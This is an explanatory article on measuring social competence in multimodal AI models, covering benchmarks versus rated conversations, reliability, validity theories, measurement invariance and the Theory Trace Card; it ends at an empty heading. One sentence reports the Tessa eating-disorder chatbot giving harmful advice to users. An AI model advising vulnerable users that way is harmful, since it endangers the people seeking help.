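# Measuring social competence in multimodal AI models: fixed benchmarks, human assessment and psychometric validity

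## What social competence tests measure and how test quality is defined

Social competence is the capacity to behave effectively and appropriately with other people. Psychologists have built tests of it for humans since the 1920s. AI researchers have recently begun to score it in multimodal models, which take in images, audio or video as well as text. They use two main methods, whose scores are easy to confuse.

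A score labelled "social competence" could come from a fixed test or from a live conversation. In a fixed test, a model might receive a short video of two colleagues, one of whom has just heard that her project is cancelled. She smiles and replies that it's fine. The model has to answer the question "How does she feel?" and earns a point for choosing "disappointed" from four options. In a live conversation, a person might spend ten minutes telling the model about a cancelled project of her own, then rate how tactful its replies were. The model's answers can't change the video, but in the conversation a clumsy early reply may make the person guarded, and the model then has to deal with that.

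The video quiz is a static benchmark, which has a fixed set of items and a fixed scoring rule. The rated conversation is a socially grounded assessment, in which people interact with the model or judge its conduct in an interaction. In *The Social Gaze of LLMs*, Liu, Rabbani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 176 publications on multimodal systems that interpret human behaviour. Of these, 89 used only benchmarks and technical metrics to evaluate the system, 73 added some human evaluation, 4 used human evaluation alone and 10 reported no evaluation. The system observes behaviour from outside in 57% of the publications and takes an active part in the interaction in only 20%.

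### Understanding people and dealing with them

The distinction between social understanding and social behaviour is much older than AI. When the psychologist Edward Thorndike introduced the concept of social intelligence in 1920, he included both understanding other people and the ability "to act wisely in human relations". Philip Vernon's 1933 definition likewise included both insight into the moods of strangers and getting along with others. In *Social Intelligence*, a review of eight decades of attempts to measure it, Weis and Süß (2005) point out that most other definitions included only one of the two. Tests tended to measure understanding, probably because it is much easier to score. In one well-known battery from the 1960s, test takers picked the facial expression that belonged with three others, or the photograph that completed a story. Its developers acknowledged that it measured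 cognitive skills and not behaviour.

Psychologists now use the term social cognition for perceiving and interpreting other people's emotions, intentions and relations. It includes theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want, intend or feel. Social competence is broader because it also includes behaviour. A person can understand a social situation well and still say the wrong thing or freeze.

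Psychiatric practice distinguishes social competence from what tests such as the Hinting Task measure. In this task, an examiner reads out ten short exchanges in which one character hints at something, and the test taker explains what that character meant. The *European Psychiatric Association guidance on assessment of cognitive impairment in schizophrenia* lists social competence among the outcomes that scores on the task help to predict, which implies that the task does not measure social competence itself.

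Other researchers have measured behaviour directly. Among the studies that Weis and Süß review, Ford and Tisak (1983) had raters judge how people behaved in an interview, such as whether they responded appropriately to the interviewer's questions. Frederiksen and colleagues (1984) had participants play a doctor interviewing a patient. Scores for these interviews had few substantial correlations with measures of academic intelligence, and some of the correlations were negative. Stricker and Rock (1990) combined observation and participation in one instrument. Participants watched a filmed conversation between a superior and a subordinate, then either answered the subordinate aloud in the superior's place or wrote down what was going on. The study's various measures of social intelligence had correlations with one another ranging from −0.08 to 0.37, which is hard to reconcile with a single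 underlying ability.

### True scores, errors and reliability

Whatever a test measures, its scores contain noise. Classical test theory, the standard framework for dealing with that noise, starts from a very simple equation:

$$X = T + E$$

Here X is the observed score, E is random error, and T is the true score, roughly the average that the same test taker would get over endlessly many independent repetitions. Because the errors have no relation to the true scores, the variances (the usual measure of spread) simply add up. Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

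$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{var}(T)}{\text{var}(X)} = \frac{\text{var}(T)}{\text{var}(T) + \text{var}(E)}$$

Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, illustrate reliability with the range of motion in the lower backs of six imaginary patients. The true angles have a variance of 9.6 and the measurement errors a variance of 12.8, so the measured angles have a variance of 22.4. Reliability is the true variance divided by the measured variance, 9.6 / 22.4, or 0.43, which means that measurement error accounts for more than half of the variance in the measured angles.

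The term "true score" is slightly misleading, because the score is true only in the sense that it is repeatable. If a large vocabulary helps on every item in an empathy test, then vocabulary is part of the true score, and retesting will not reveal its influence.

Nobody can observe T, so researchers estimate reliability from sets of scores that ought to agree. Test-retest reliability is the agreement between scores when the same subjects take the same test twice. Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between scores on differently worded versions of one test. For language models, Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, treats prompts with the same meaning but different wording, option labels or response formats as parallel forms. Inter-rater reliability is the agreement between people who score the same performance, and it matters most for rated conversations because they have no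 answer key. Researchers also report internal consistency, the degree to which the items of one test correlate with each other, usually as Cronbach's alpha. However, Tsui, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*, caution that alpha has serious statistical flaws.

These figures can come apart. Two raters may agree perfectly about a conversation that would have gone quite differently the next morning.

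### The intraclass correlation and its cut-offs

The commonest summary figure for retests and for raters is the intraclass correlation, or ICC: the share of score variance due to lasting differences between subjects. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, write it for a retest as

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between individuals}}{\text{variance between individuals} + \text{error variance} + \text{variance between sessions}}$$

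The last term in the denominator covers changes that affect everybody, such as practice, which an ordinary correlation leaves out. If three people score 10, 20 and 30 in the first session and 15, 25 and 35 in the second, the ordinary correlation is a perfect 1.00, but an ICC for absolute agreement is 0.89 because every score rose by five points. Koo and Li count ten forms of the ICC, so an ICC is hard to interpret unless its form is reported. Some forms measure whether scores are identical, others only whether they rise and fall together. Some give the reliability of a single rater, others that of the average of several raters, which is generally higher.

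The verbal labels for ICC values also vary between papers. Koo and Li call values below 0.50 poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good and anything higher excellent. Hedge and colleagues use an older convention, with 0.40 as moderate, 0.60 as good and 0.80 as excellent. An ICC of 0.65 is therefore moderate under Koo and Li's convention but good under the older one. For theory-of-mind tests, Tsui and colleagues consider retest and inter-rater reliability satisfactory at an ICC of 0.75 or an ordinary correlation of 0.70. For internal consistency, they accept 0.70 in early research and prefer 0.80 for rigorous use. Koo and Li warn that there is no standard value for acceptable reliability, and they advise readers to judge the 95% confidence interval instead of the single estimate.

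One reason for their warning is that reliability depends on who takes the test. The variance between individuals is in the numerator of the ICC, so a group of similar people produces a low ICC even when the measurement is precise. *Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) gives the example of a reaction-time task in which the noise has a variance of 30. With the same instrument, reliability is 0.87 (200 / 230) if the variance between people is 200, but only 0.14 (5 / 35) if it is 5.

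Hedge and colleagues found this in real data when they gave students a set of classic laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. In the flanker task, a participant reports which way an arrow points while neighbouring arrows point the same way or the opposite way. Plain reaction times on the easy trials had a typical error of 24 milliseconds and an ICC of 0.74. The slowing caused by conflicting arrows, which is what psychologists care about, had a smaller error, 15 milliseconds, but a lower ICC, 0.40. Nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount, so it is hard to rank people by it. The paper's title refers to the fact that experimenters favour tasks that produce the same effect in everybody, and such tasks are bad at telling people apart.

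A low retest figure does not by itself mean a test is bad. *Are we capturing individual differences?* (2025) makes this point about social cognition tasks, which can show an effect reliably but fail to distinguish between individuals. The same applies to AI models. If ten models all score between 88% and 91%, small errors will change their ranking, and the ICC across them will be low however carefully the testers worked.

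### Why reliability limits validity

Most evidence about the meaning of a score consists of correlations with something else, and noise shrinks correlations. The reason takes only a few steps. Take two measures, x and y, whose errors have nothing to do with each other. The errors then add nothing to the covariance, which is the numerator of the correlation; it comes entirely from the true scores. They do inflate the spread of each measure, and the spreads form the denominator. Since the standard deviation of an observed score equals that of the true score divided by the square root of the reliability, the result is

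$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_x \times \text{reliability}_y}$$

Charles Spearman showed in the early twentieth century that measurement error weakens the observed correlation between two measures. The expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose a video quiz and a rating of conduct have a true correlation of 0.50 and reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.70. Researchers should then expect to observe a correlation of about 0.32, and shared variance to fall from 25% to roughly 10%. Somebody who overlooked the reliabilities could easily report that the quiz has little to do with conduct.

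The expected correlation between a test and another measure also cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability, even when the true relation is perfect and the other measure is free of error. For Lin's example of a test with a reliability of 0.40, the limit is 0.63.

Researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. For two tasks that require people to hold back a response, Hedge and colleagues observed a correlation of 0.52 and obtained 0.90 after correction. The corrected figure would suggest that the tasks measure practically the same ability rather than two related ones, but they offer the corrected figures only as illustrations. The correction increases the size of every correlation whenever the reliabilities are below 1, and its result is subject to the uncertainty in the observed correlation and both reliability estimates.

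The formula also fails when the errors are correlated. Scores on two multiple-choice tests with the same layout can correlate even if the tests measure unrelated attributes, because some test takers handle the layout better than others. Psychologists call this a method effect. It raises correlations, while random noise lowers them, so an observed correlation of 0.32 could in principle come from attributes that are strongly related or not related at all.

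Poor reliability also weakens comparisons between groups. Noise widens the spread of scores within each group, which makes the gap between groups look smaller relative to that spread. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) uses this argument to reject some researchers' claim that poor reliability matters only for ranking individuals.

### What a score is evidence of

High reliability does not establish what a score means. Lin compares this to a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time but provides almost no information about the water.

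Social competence is a construct, an attribute that testers cannot observe directly and must infer from responses. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the named construct. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the profession's reference work, published by the American Educational Research Association in a 2014 edition, applies validity to an interpretation of scores for a particular use and treats the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as a mistake. Each interpretation therefore needs its own evidence. For example, a video quiz might support the claim that a model recognises acted emotions in short clips, but not the claim that it would handle a grieving user well.

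Much of the evidence for a test's validity comes from comparing its scores with other measures. Convergent validity means that scores agree with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity means that they agree less with measures of different constructs. *Reliability and Validity of a Short Version* (2026) examined both for a Norwegian version of The Awareness of Social Inference Test (TASIT), in which people watch acted scenes and answer questions about feelings and intentions. To assess convergent validity, the researchers compared TASIT with a facial emotion recognition test, an empathy questionnaire and the Hinting Task. For discriminant validity, they used measures of working memory, mental flexibility, mental health and fatigue. If TASIT scores had correlated more strongly with working memory than with the Hinting Task, it would be doubtful that the test measures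 social inference.

Early tests of social intelligence often failed to distinguish it from verbal or academic intelligence. According to Weis and Süß, the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which included a section on choosing the best ending for a joke, correlated at up to 0.70 with verbal intelligence and showed no convergence with other social measures. Keating (1978) gave people three written tests of social intelligence and three academic tests, and found that the social tests agreed with each other no better than they agreed with the academic ones. In Ford and Tisak's study, which used rated interviews, the social measures did form a separate cluster.

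Behavioural measures and written tests of social competence differ in method as well as content. An interview rating and an academic test would probably give different results even if both measured the same ability, because one is a conversation and the other is an exam. Behaviour may be the more direct measure, and written tests may partly measure verbal intelligence, but the difference in method could also separate their scores. Weis and Süß suspect that method explains a substantial part of the findings in this literature, and they recommend designs that measure several constructs with several methods each. For example, if a written empathy quiz correlates at 0.60 with a written logic quiz but at 0.20 with rated empathy in an interview, the scores group more by format than by the ability being tested.

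Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts a later outcome that matters. It is a separate requirement because a test could correlate well with similar tests without predicting any such outcome. Keating also checked his tests against effective social functioning as reported by peers, and the social tests predicted it no better than the academic ones did.

Most problems with a test fall under two standard threats. The first is construct underrepresentation, where a test captures too little of the construct, as when an anxiety questionnaire covers only bodily reactions and omits thoughts and feelings. Any quiz about recorded video has this problem if the claim concerns social competence, because it gives the test-taker no chance to act. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where something outside the construct affects the score. For example, a mathematics test with long,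 wordy problems partly measures reading. Liu and colleagues note that Social-IQ, an early benchmark of video clips with multiple-choice questions, allowed models to exploit biases in the dataset without really understanding the scene. Rated conversations can also have this problem, since raters may reward fluency or flattery. Comparing people with models also requires measurement invariance, which means that members of both groups with the same level of the construct have the same distribution of item responses.

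### Two meanings of ecological validity

People who prefer live conversation to video quizzes usually say that conversation has more ecological validity. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and a property of the environment. For example, a raised voice has high ecological validity as a sign of anger if raised voices and anger mostly go together where a person lives, and low ecological validity if people there shout for all sorts of reasons. Brunswik's term describes cues, so an experiment cannot have ecological validity in his sense.

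Brunswik did care about whether experiments generalise, but he called this “representative design”, not “ecological validity”. In a representative design, the researcher samples situations and tasks from a stated target environment, much as a pollster samples voters from a stated population. In a short commentary, *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) try to separate the two ideas again after psychologists had conflated them for decades.

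Ecological validity now has a looser meaning. Neuropsychologists, who must decide from test results whether a patient can cope at home, commonly define it as the relationship between performance on tests and behaviour in a variety of real settings. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments* (2024) separates this from verisimilitude, the degree to which the demands of a test resemble those of everyday life. Verisimilitude can be judged without data. Replacing a written story with a film clip makes a multimodal benchmark look more like daily life, but researchers would have to compare the new scores with behaviour in real settings to find out whether the two are more closely related.

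In a longer paper, *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) criticize the looser use of the term. They argue that researchers seldom define it and mostly use it to dismiss experiments they dislike. These researchers tend to rank studies from artificial to natural and from simple to complex, but neither scale has agreed units. The dispute is old. When the psychologist Wesley Mills complained that cats in small boxes could not behave naturally, Edward Thorndike, who had built the boxes, replied that Mills had not named anything concrete that was wrong with them.

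"The real world" is also a poor target because it covers many different situations. Holleman and colleagues cite a study in which pairs of people baking a cake together rarely looked at each other. The researchers concluded that they could not generalise about how much partners look at each other in any given real-world interaction. Baking a cake differs from sitting in a waiting room or sharing a meal, so studies should specify the context instead of using the label "real world".

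The criticism is fair, but the looser sense is now too well established to avoid, and naming the setting answers most of the objection. From here on, ecological validity means the degree to which test results hold for behaviour in the settings of interest, which must be stated each time. For example, high scores on clips of acted quarrels might predict fairly well how accurately a model flags tense moments in recorded meetings, but poorly how it talks to a frightened patient.

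## Theoretical arguments about using human tests on models

Psychologists agree that a test score needs supporting evidence, but they disagree about what that evidence has to show. The profession's standard definition of validity, which Shepard (2016) quotes in *Evaluating test validity*, requires support from evidence and theory but does not specify what kind of evidence. Four influential accounts are more specific, and each would require a developer to do something different before calling a model socially competent.

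### Four accounts of validity

Most psychological attributes have no perfect measure to check a test against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed checking the test against a theory instead. They called this theory a nomological network, which is a set of laws, often only statistical, that connect a construct to other constructs and to what people can observe. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores follow the pattern the network predicts.

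Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat when he is told he has failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for a tester who only wants to predict sweating, but one who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety must also address rival explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. In the example, X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and patients with anxiety states have the highest average score. Its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

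A developer who followed this account would have to say in advance what a model's video-quiz score should and shouldn't correlate with. They might predict that high-scoring models give more tactful replies in rated conversations, that scores fall when someone blurs the faces, and that scores have little to do with how many film plots a model knows. The developer can't simply reuse the human network, because its laws describe people. Researchers may not have done this work for people either, so a human test's validity may be in doubt before any model takes it. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

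Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) combined the separate kinds of validity into one overall judgement about what a score means and the actions people base on it. He listed six aspects: the content of the tasks, the mental processes they actually engage, the way the scoring combines the answers, how far the results generalise, correlations with outside measures, and the consequences of use. The scoring aspect is easy to overlook. When a quiz is scored by its total, a model can make up for wrong answers about intentions with right answers about emotions, which makes sense only if one ability can substitute for the other in social life.

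The consequences of using a test count against its validity only when a flaw in the test caused them. Suppose a hospital chooses a chatbot to talk to bereaved relatives because it scored well on a video quiz, and the chatbot turns out to be tactless. The quiz did not test conduct, so the harm is evidence against interpreting its score as a measure of social competence. If the chatbot instead does well with relatives and the hospital then dismisses its bereavement counsellors, the score may still be valid, and the dismissals are a matter of social policy.

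Messick also described how familiar material can make a test too easy, such as when a musician in a sight-reading exam gets a piece she has already practised. Contamination, where a model's training data includes test items or answers, causes the same problem on a much larger scale.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations alone don't establish this, however well they fit a theory. For example, quiz scores might correlate with rated tact across forty models just because larger models do better at everything. The quiz would still not measure tact unless differences in tact caused differences in quiz scores.

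Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, lets people choose what to claim from test scores, but they have to write out the argument from the raw answers to the conclusion, including its assumptions. Someone then has to check whether each step is plausible. A developer can do this without first deciding whether models have social abilities in any deep sense, which probably makes Kane's account the most practical of the four. It is also the most permissive, because a claim can pass without proof that an underlying attribute exists.

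### Kane's chain for a score of 80%

Suppose a model answers 200 questions about short video clips, each with four options. It gets 160 right, or 80%, and its developer claims that it is socially competent. Kane's account divides the inference from the answers to that claim into scoring, generalisation and extrapolation.

Scoring is the inference from a model's answers to its score. It depends on an answer key, which for social questions is rarely a plain matter of fact. If the scriptwriter meant a character to be disappointed but a third of human viewers think she is relieved, a model that picks "relieved" hasn't clearly made a mistake. The developer should therefore report where the key came from and how well human viewers agree with it. A table in *Validation of educational assessments* lists this sort of evidence for the scoring step, including trials of the item wording and response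 options.

Interpreting the score also requires knowing how many questions the model could get right without watching the clips. Random guessing would get 25% right. If we crudely assume that the model guesses at random on every question it can't answer, a score of 80% means it can answer about 73% of them, since (0.80 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.73. A better check is to give it the questions without the clips. If it still gets 60%, most of its right answers didn't need the video, so the quiz largely tests reading.

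Generalisation is the inference from these 200 questions to all the questions the developer might have asked. If the questions are independent, sampling error gives a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 86%, but they seldom are. If the clips come from 20 films, with ten questions about each, and answers about the same film correlate at 0.2, the 200 questions carry about as much information as 71 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 71% to 89%. More films would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct a biased selection. If every film is an American drama, the result applies only to American dramas. The developer needs a sampling plan, an adequate number of films and some clips that are too new to be in the training data, because a model might score 80% on old clips and 65% on new ones.

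Extrapolation is the inference from quiz performance to behavior outside the quiz, and none of the evidence so far bears on how the model treats people. A realistic setting helps a little. To test the inference directly, researchers could give many models the quiz and then have them talk with people in the setting of interest, for example telling airline passengers that their luggage is lost, while judges who don't know the quiz scores rate the models' conduct. Even a strong correlation between scores and ratings would only show that higher-scoring models tend to behave better. To learn whether a score of 80% is good enough, the developer would have to look at how models that score near 80% behave.

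A strong step can't make up for a weak one. With a flawless answer key and ten thousand clips, the developer could be very sure that the model picks the expected answer about 80% of the time, but would still know nothing about how tactful it is.

With people, testers can sometimes extrapolate beyond the test on little evidence, because test takers have relevant experience and skills that the test doesn't measure. Somebody who can spot embarrassment on a stranger's face has usually been embarrassed herself and has had years of practice at smoothing things over. Hernández-Orallo points out in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* that taxonomies of human abilities may group essentially different abilities together simply because they are correlated in our species. They may not be correlated in a model, in which case its ability to recognize embarrassment gives little reason to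 expect it to handle embarrassment well.

### Measurement invariance

Comparing the model's 80% with a human average of, say, 85% also requires measurement invariance, which has a formal definition:

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

X stands for the responses to the test items, ξ for the test taker's true level of the construct, and g for the group, here people or models. F is the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a response at or below each possible value, and the vertical bar means "given". Under invariance, people and models with the same level of the construct have the same probability of each response. The groups may still differ in average ability, so a test of judging embarrassment could be invariant even if models were much worse at it than people.

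A simple equation for a single item shows where invariance can fail:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Xᵢ is the response to item i. The intercept α is the expected response when ξ is zero. The loading λ is how much the expected response rises when ξ rises by one unit, so it shows how strongly the item reflects the construct. ε is everything else that affects the response, including noise.

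The table compares people with two invented families of models on a test with two items, each scored from 1 to 5. The variable ξ is 0 for an average person and 1 for someone one standard deviation above average, and the example ignores noise.

| Test takers | Item 1 | Item 2 | Total at ξ = 0 | Total at ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 + ξ | 3 + ξ | 6 | 8 |
| Model family A | 3 + 2ξ | 3 | 6 | 8 |
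| Model family B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

A person with a total of 8 is better than average. In family A the total tracks the construct as well as it does in people, but only through item 1. If a tester replaced item 1 with a second item like item 2, every model in the family would score 6, whatever its ability. In family B both loadings are zero. Every model scores 8 regardless of ξ, perhaps because its training favoured a certain style of answer, so the score is no evidence about the construct.

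Researchers use confirmatory factor analysis to estimate the intercepts and loadings for each group and test whether they differ between groups. Metric invariance requires only equal loadings, which is not enough for comparing averages. If an item has equal loadings but an intercept of 4 for models and 3 for people, models are expected to score one point higher than people at every level of ability.

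### The charge of ontological error

In a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop giving models human tests and develop tests specific to AI. They call it an ontological error to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the same human trait unless someone has shown that the measurement also works for models. They compare this to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

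One argument against using human tests on models is that test developers choose items and estimate loadings for a defined population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and no model belongs to that population. Another is that human constructs may not fit models, because a human trait summarises regularities in the behaviour of creatures with bodies and social lives, and a model's behaviour may have other regularities that need different traits to describe them.

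Sühr and colleagues also think that much of the supporting evidence is too easy to produce. On a personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, human averages lie near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample. A model that answers "agree a little" to everything can also score near the middle. It gets 4 for agreeing that it is outgoing and, after reverse scoring, 2 for agreeing that it is quiet, which averages to 3. This is a good objection to questionnaires, but it has less force against a quiz with an answer key, because a model can't reach 80% by always choosing the same option.

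In their own test, they gave a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times. One item is about whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people but 0.25 in GPT-4's answers. Squaring the loadings shows that open-mindedness explains about 36% of the item's variance for people and 6% for GPT-4.

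The comparison is weakened because the human loading comes from differences between 470 people, while GPT-4's comes from differences between 100 runs of one model. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that a measurement model for differences between people doesn't support causal conclusions about a single person. One person who filled in the questionnaire 100 times might well fail to reproduce the usual loadings too, since much of the variation would come from mood and boredom. Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied, as one might expect from asking a single respondent the same questions repeatedly.

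They concede that treating one model as a population is disputable, and they report that invariance also failed when they created variety by assigning the model different personas. A comparison across many models would be more relevant, but it is hard to say what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few base models.

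The argument is also weaker than the word "ontological" suggests. A robot arm clearly has no pulse, but Sühr and colleagues admit that nobody can prove models lack personality, and that researchers can only check whether the human measurement model fits the models' answers. Missing evidence doesn't establish that the trait is absent. They adopt the definition by Borsboom and colleagues, under which existence does matter, and illustrate it with working memory. Psychologists began to hypothesise in 1974 that working memory was distinct from short-term memory, and decades of experiments followed before the evidence favoured two connected but distinct components. By that standard, it is too early to say whether models have human-like social abilities.

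Their case for putting the burden of proof on the tester still holds, but it applies to some ways of measuring social competence more than others. Psychologists define personality as including feeling and thinking, whereas competence shows in behaviour, which observers can judge in a model without deciding what it feels. The argument is strongest against inferring a model's behaviour from its quiz results, because that inference relies on regularities that psychologists have found only in people.

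The same criticism applies to tests written for AI. A new intelligence benchmark may correlate with older ones simply because they all reflect how much computing power went into training the models. Researchers can examine this possibility by correlating scores across many models. Invariance can also fail between models. MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra training on law raises the average score far more than extra training on chemistry. Hardly anyone would call that an increase in general intelligence. A social benchmark made up mostly of arguments between couples would have the same weakness.

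Sühr and colleagues accept benchmarks for ranking models. When other researchers rebuilt the test sets of two famous image benchmarks, the models' accuracies changed considerably but their order stayed the same. However, such rankings are stable only among models with the same training data, so they don't justify ranking models against people.

### Borrowing methods without borrowing tests

A year earlier, at the same conference, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that AI evaluation should learn from how we test humans. This is less opposed to the later view than it sounds, because they want to borrow the methods of psychometrics: estimating the characteristics of each item, choosing items to suit each model, and inferring a latent ability from the answers instead of averaging over a fixed set.

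A standard equation from psychometrics shows how this works:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates high from low ability, much like a loading. If a is 1, two models with abilities of 2 and 3 have 88% and 95% chances of success on an item of difficulty 0, so the item hardly distinguishes them. On an item of difficulty 2.5, their chances are 38% and 62%. An adaptive test uses the early answers to choose items like the second one, so it needs fewer questions.

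Psychometric techniques can be applied to AI without giving a model a test written for people. Sühr and colleagues object to the human tests themselves, but they recommend factor analysis and nomological networks and regard the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* as a possible blueprint for AI. Hernández-Orallo similarly gives six reasons against using human tests directly on AI but thinks that ignoring the techniques behind them would be a mistake. One of his reasons, that the system that solves one test is typically not the system that solves another, is weaker now that a general-purpose model can take them all. Another, that developers can build or train a system for a particular test, still holds.

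Both position papers favour psychometric methods, and neither needs human tests to apply them, but they differ over how much the methods can achieve. The equation above has a single a and a single b for each item, which means that an item is equally hard for all test takers of equal ability. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers cannot take this property, measurement invariance, for granted between models. Zhuang and colleagues expect adaptive testing to uncover the latent traits behind the scores. But the equation will yield an estimate of θ from almost any set of right and wrong answers, and only outside evidence can show that θ deserves a name like "social understanding". Their proposal looks useful for reducing the expense of benchmarks and dealing with faulty items, but not for resolving doubts about what the scores mean.

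Psychologists who study animals and infants have been testing minds unlike those of adult humans for longer than AI researchers have. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell recommends their practices to people who test models. Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans couldn't do arithmetic. He knew when to stop tapping by reading tiny changes in the questioner's expression, and his remarkable ability to do this could pass for a social skill.

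Mitchell's other main case is a test of social judgement in infants. In a 2007 study, infants watched a puppet struggle up a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down, and almost all of them then reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful characters. In 2012, a second group noticed that the puppet bounced at the top after being helped, and found that the infants' choices depended on which scenes included bouncing. One of the original researchers replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have hidden the puppet's goal. In 2024, 17 years after the original study, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

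Testers could treat a video quiz in the same way. In the earlier clip about the cancelled project, a model might answer "disappointed" because it follows the situation, or because it has learned that in films a smile with "it's fine" usually hides something. A second clip could keep the smile and the words but have the project approved. If the model still answers "disappointed", it was relying on the smile and the words. Mitchell's group found a similar problem in abstract puzzles. When three AI reasoning models produced a correct solution, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

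Controls like these can also show that a model has an ability despite a low score. On picture versions of the puzzles, the models sometimes stated the right rule but failed to apply it because they misjudged the size of the grid. A multimodal model could likewise fail a social question because it can't make out a face in poor light. That would be a limitation for a user who needs help with video, but it wouldn't be evidence of poor social reasoning.

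The comparative approach is the most convincing answer to the charge of ontological error, because it lets researchers test a specific claim about an unfamiliar mind without assuming that a human scale fits it. But a control experiment only rules out explanations that somebody has thought of, and a published control may end up in the next model's training data, a problem that doesn't arise with infants. Experiments like Pfungst's are also designed to test whether an ability is present, and don't by themselves provide a scale on which a model could score 80%.

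### The Theory Trace Card

Good controls depend on knowing which ability a benchmark is meant to measure. *Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) argues that for many social benchmarks this has not been specified. Its opening example is Tessa, an eating-disorder helpline chatbot that its operator withdrew after it gave harmful advice. The paper blames such failures partly on benchmarks with no stated theory linking the task to the ability. Some benchmark developers use an everyday word such as "empathy" with no theory behind it. Others cite a theory without saying which parts of it the task exercises, or name the parts but not how they relate. Developers also tend not to state the limits on applying the scores to real use.

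Theory of mind is one of their examples. Language models are usually tested with a short story in which a character holds a mistaken belief, and the model has to predict what that character thinks. These stories don't test the understanding of feelings, which is also part of theory of mind. Empathy has several parts too. Concern for another person is different from becoming distressed oneself, but on a benchmark with a single score, a model that comforts an upset user may get the same score as one that mirrors the user's distress.

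The proposed remedy is a short form that accompanies a benchmark or an evaluation. Its four parts cover the theory and its components, the components that the task exercises, the task and its scoring rule, and the inference from scores to ability, with its limitations. In a worked example for an imaginary empathy test, the theory has four components: sharing feelings, telling one's own feelings from another's, taking another's perspective, and regulating emotion. The task is to pick an emotion label for a short description of someone's situation. The completed form limits the interpretation of the score to perspective taking, lists the other three components as untested, and includes a warning that the labels may reflect Western assumptions. Filling in such a form for the video quiz would have made it harder for a developer to claim that the model was socially competent.

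If a claim is broader than the test supports, narrowing it in the documentation fixes the problem. For example, "recognises acted emotions in short clips" is an adequate description if the clips cover a fair range of acted emotions. But if the wording of the options gives the answers away, or the clips were in the training data, even the narrower claim may be false, and someone has to run an experiment to find out.

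The empathy card has this problem. It records an inference from a correct label to perspective taking without testing it. A model could choose "sad" because the description mentions a funeral, without working out anybody's point of view. Cronbach and Meehl criticized claims that stop at this stage: "Rationalization is not construct validation." A completed card might even make a weak benchmark look credible.

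Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues acknowledge that explicit assumptions can be wrong, that two people may reasonably fill in the same card differently, and that a card won't stop readers from seeing human qualities in a machine. They base their diagnosis on a selection of well-known benchmarks, not a systematic count. They give worked examples but don't test whether readers of a card draw more careful conclusions.

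The card is most useful where people disagree about the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagined two psychologists, one who defines aggressiveness as open attack and another who also includes suppressed hostility. The same evidence can persuade one that a test is valid and the other that it isn't. A user who rejects the test author's theory has to validate the test again, but will only know this if the author has written the theory down.

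## How repeatable and coherent human tests of social cognition are

Many of the human tests that researchers now give to AI models began as clinical tests of whether a patient has trouble reading other people. Psychologists have since checked how well they work, mostly by testing patients and students. A test that gives unstable or puzzling results for people is a poor basis for comparing people with models.

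### What the test taker does

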